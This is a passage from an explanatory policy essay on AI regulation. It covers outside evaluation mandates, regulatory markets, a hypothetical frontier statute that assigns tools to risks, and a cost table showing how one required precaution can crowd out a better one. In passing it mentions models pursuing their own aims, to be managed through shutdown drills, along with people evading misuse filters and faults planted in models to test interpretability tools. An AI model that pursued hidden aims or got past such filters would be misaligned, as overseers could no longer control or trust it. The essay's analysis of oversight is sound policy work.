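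Something similar happened to mandatory outside evaluation in the US. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required it but dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, although Illinois kept a version. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. If that pattern continues, principles may become binding rules only where companies already follow them.

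The 2026 amendments did add one way to make a vague duty specific for a single company. If the AI Office investigates an AI system that a company built on its own general-purpose model, the company can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding. The Office has to publish the decision, so others can learn from it.

It may be right to leave a principle vague for years if the evidence doesn't arrive. But outsiders can't tell whether officials are waiting for evidence or avoiding a fight. A statute could require the regulator to publish a reasoned decision on each review date to tighten, keep or drop the duty. It also needs a default in case the regulator misses the date, such as this (invented) one:

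> If the regulator has not published its decision by the review date, each developer shall give an evaluator chosen by the regulator 30 business days to test every new model before release. This duty ends when the regulator publishes its decision.

The delay would give developers a reason to press for a decision. Officials who like the default might miss the date on purpose, but the extra testing would at least produce some of the evidence they need.

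### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes taking the choice of methods away from both officials and developers. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve that outcome, and every company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements, check compliance and penalise violations. A bank's regulator might, for instance, build software that constantly samples the bank's transactions.

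Hadfield, who listed an affiliation with OpenAI, and Clark, who listed one with Anthropic, want to solve two problems. Legislators don't understand the technology well enough to write detailed rules, and industry standards bodies make choices about values that voters should control. Competition would reward private regulators that find cheaper or better methods. These methods could change without a new law, so nobody would have to wait for officials to turn a principle into a detailed rule. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have a narrower job, judging each developer's precautions rather than making and enforcing rules.

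The proposal suits hazards that the government can count. If fraud rises at the banks that one private regulator supervises, the government can withdraw that regulator's licence. But suppose two private regulators each supervise three AI developers for ten years, and nobody uses a model in a biological attack. The government would have learned almost nothing about which regulator was better, and developers would probably choose the cheaper or more lenient one, as builders did with certifiers in New Zealand. Hadfield and Clark accept that their proposal won't work everywhere. In AI, governments could try it first on misuse filters and on ordinary mistakes by agents.

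### A worked assignment

Suppose a statute on frontier developers takes effect on 1 January 2028. The dates and duties here are invented.

| Part of the problem | Tool | Sign that it is failing | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Prescriptive rule: encryption, access limits and a log of every copy | Hired attackers copy the weights of a company that passed its inspection | January 2030 |
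| Biological misuse | Performance standard for filters, for models above a screening score | Real sessions contain more misuse than the tests predicted | January 2029, then yearly |
| Cyber ability | Capability threshold that triggers safeguards and early notice to defenders, with strict liability for break-ins by a developer's own agents | Investigators trace serious attacks to models below the threshold | July 2028, then every six months |
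| A model's own aims | Management duty, with compulsory shutdown drills | Outside testers keep finding faults that developers' reports leave out | January 2029, then yearly |
| Unforeseen harms | Strict liability, with a duty to keep logs | Victims lose because they can't prove what caused the harm, or win and don't get paid | January 2031 |

The controls that protect model weights are well understood and quick to inspect, so the main danger is that a developer skips them. A developer may substitute a control that works as well. A yearly exercise with hired attackers shows whether the required controls are still good enough. Basic controls change slowly, so it is reasonable to review the requirements every two years, but a confirmed theft should trigger a review at once. As in the EU code, the duty to secure weights ends for any model less capable than one that people can already download.

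*Biological misuse.* Filters are easier to test than a model's usefulness in a laboratory, so the statute limits how many hazardous requests they may let through and how many legitimate ones they may block. The screening score only determines which models need a filter. For models with open weights, where filters don't help, the developer has to show that hired experts could not restore the dangerous ability by retraining the model. The regulator reviews the limits every year because people keep finding new ways past filters.

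*Cyber ability.* A high score triggers safeguards rather than a ban, because defenders need the same skill. The developer has to give defenders early access so that they can fix flaws before attackers have the same model. The review comes every six months because open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months. By summer, a freely downloadable model may reach a threshold set in January. Restricting the closed model would then achieve little, and the regulator should put more effort into helping defenders. Strict liability is appropriate for break-ins by a developer's own agents, because the developer holds the logs and can usually afford the damages.

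For risks from a model's own aims, no technique or test is good enough to require as proof of safety, so developers have to run tests, report near misses and explain what they changed as a result. Shutdown drills don't prove safety either, but they cost little enough to require. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The statute adopts this principle and extends it to near misses, because otherwise lawyers would tell engineers to write less down. A fall in reports could mean that models are safer or that companies are disclosing less, so the regulator compares the reports with what outside testers find. The duty could become stricter if, for example, interpretability tools repeatedly found faults that researchers had secretly planted in large models.

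*Unforeseen harms.* Nobody can write a rule or a test for a danger nobody has thought of, but liability gives developers a reason to look for it. The first review comes after three years because lawsuits are slow. Many will settle, so the statute requires developers to tell the regulator the technical facts of each settled claim. When the same kind of harm keeps appearing, the regulator can foresee it and should write a specific duty to address it. Damages can't cover the largest catastrophes, so the statute also needs an emergency power to stop a model.

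The EU's experience also suggests that every part depending on a technical document, such as the test procedure for filters, should have a simpler version that applies if the document is late. For filters, this could be a duty to hire outside testers and publish their results.

### When one tool weakens another

Tools that work well separately can interfere with each other. Suppose that after a hacking incident, the legislature adds a rule requiring staff to read every conversation a filter flags. A developer has thought of a better precaution, software that looks for suspicious patterns across all of a user's sessions. The two precautions catch many of the same attacks. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

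| Precaution | Cost | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Staff review | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Pattern software | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Both | 14 | 18 | 32 |

Under strict liability without the rule, the developer pays the total cost and chooses the software, which brings that total to $28 million a year. With the rule, it has to pay for staff review, and it still adds the software because that lowers the total from $38 million to $32 million. The rule wastes $4 million a year, but the developer still uses the better precaution.

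Now suppose that courts treat compliance with the rule as good evidence of care, so a developer that complies expects to pay only a quarter of the harm. Staff review alone then costs the developer 6 + 8 = $14 million, and both precautions cost it 14 + 4.5 = $18.5 million. The developer can legally drop the software, and does so even though it is the better method, which raises the total cost to society to $38 million.

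The drafter can prevent this by stating that following a required method does not reduce damages. Developers will object that they would be paying for both the state's chosen method and the harm it failed to prevent. The answer is to let them replace staff review with the software if they show that the software protects at least as well, which would bring the total back to $28 million. In practice nobody would have the table's figures, so a side-by-side trial would have to come first.
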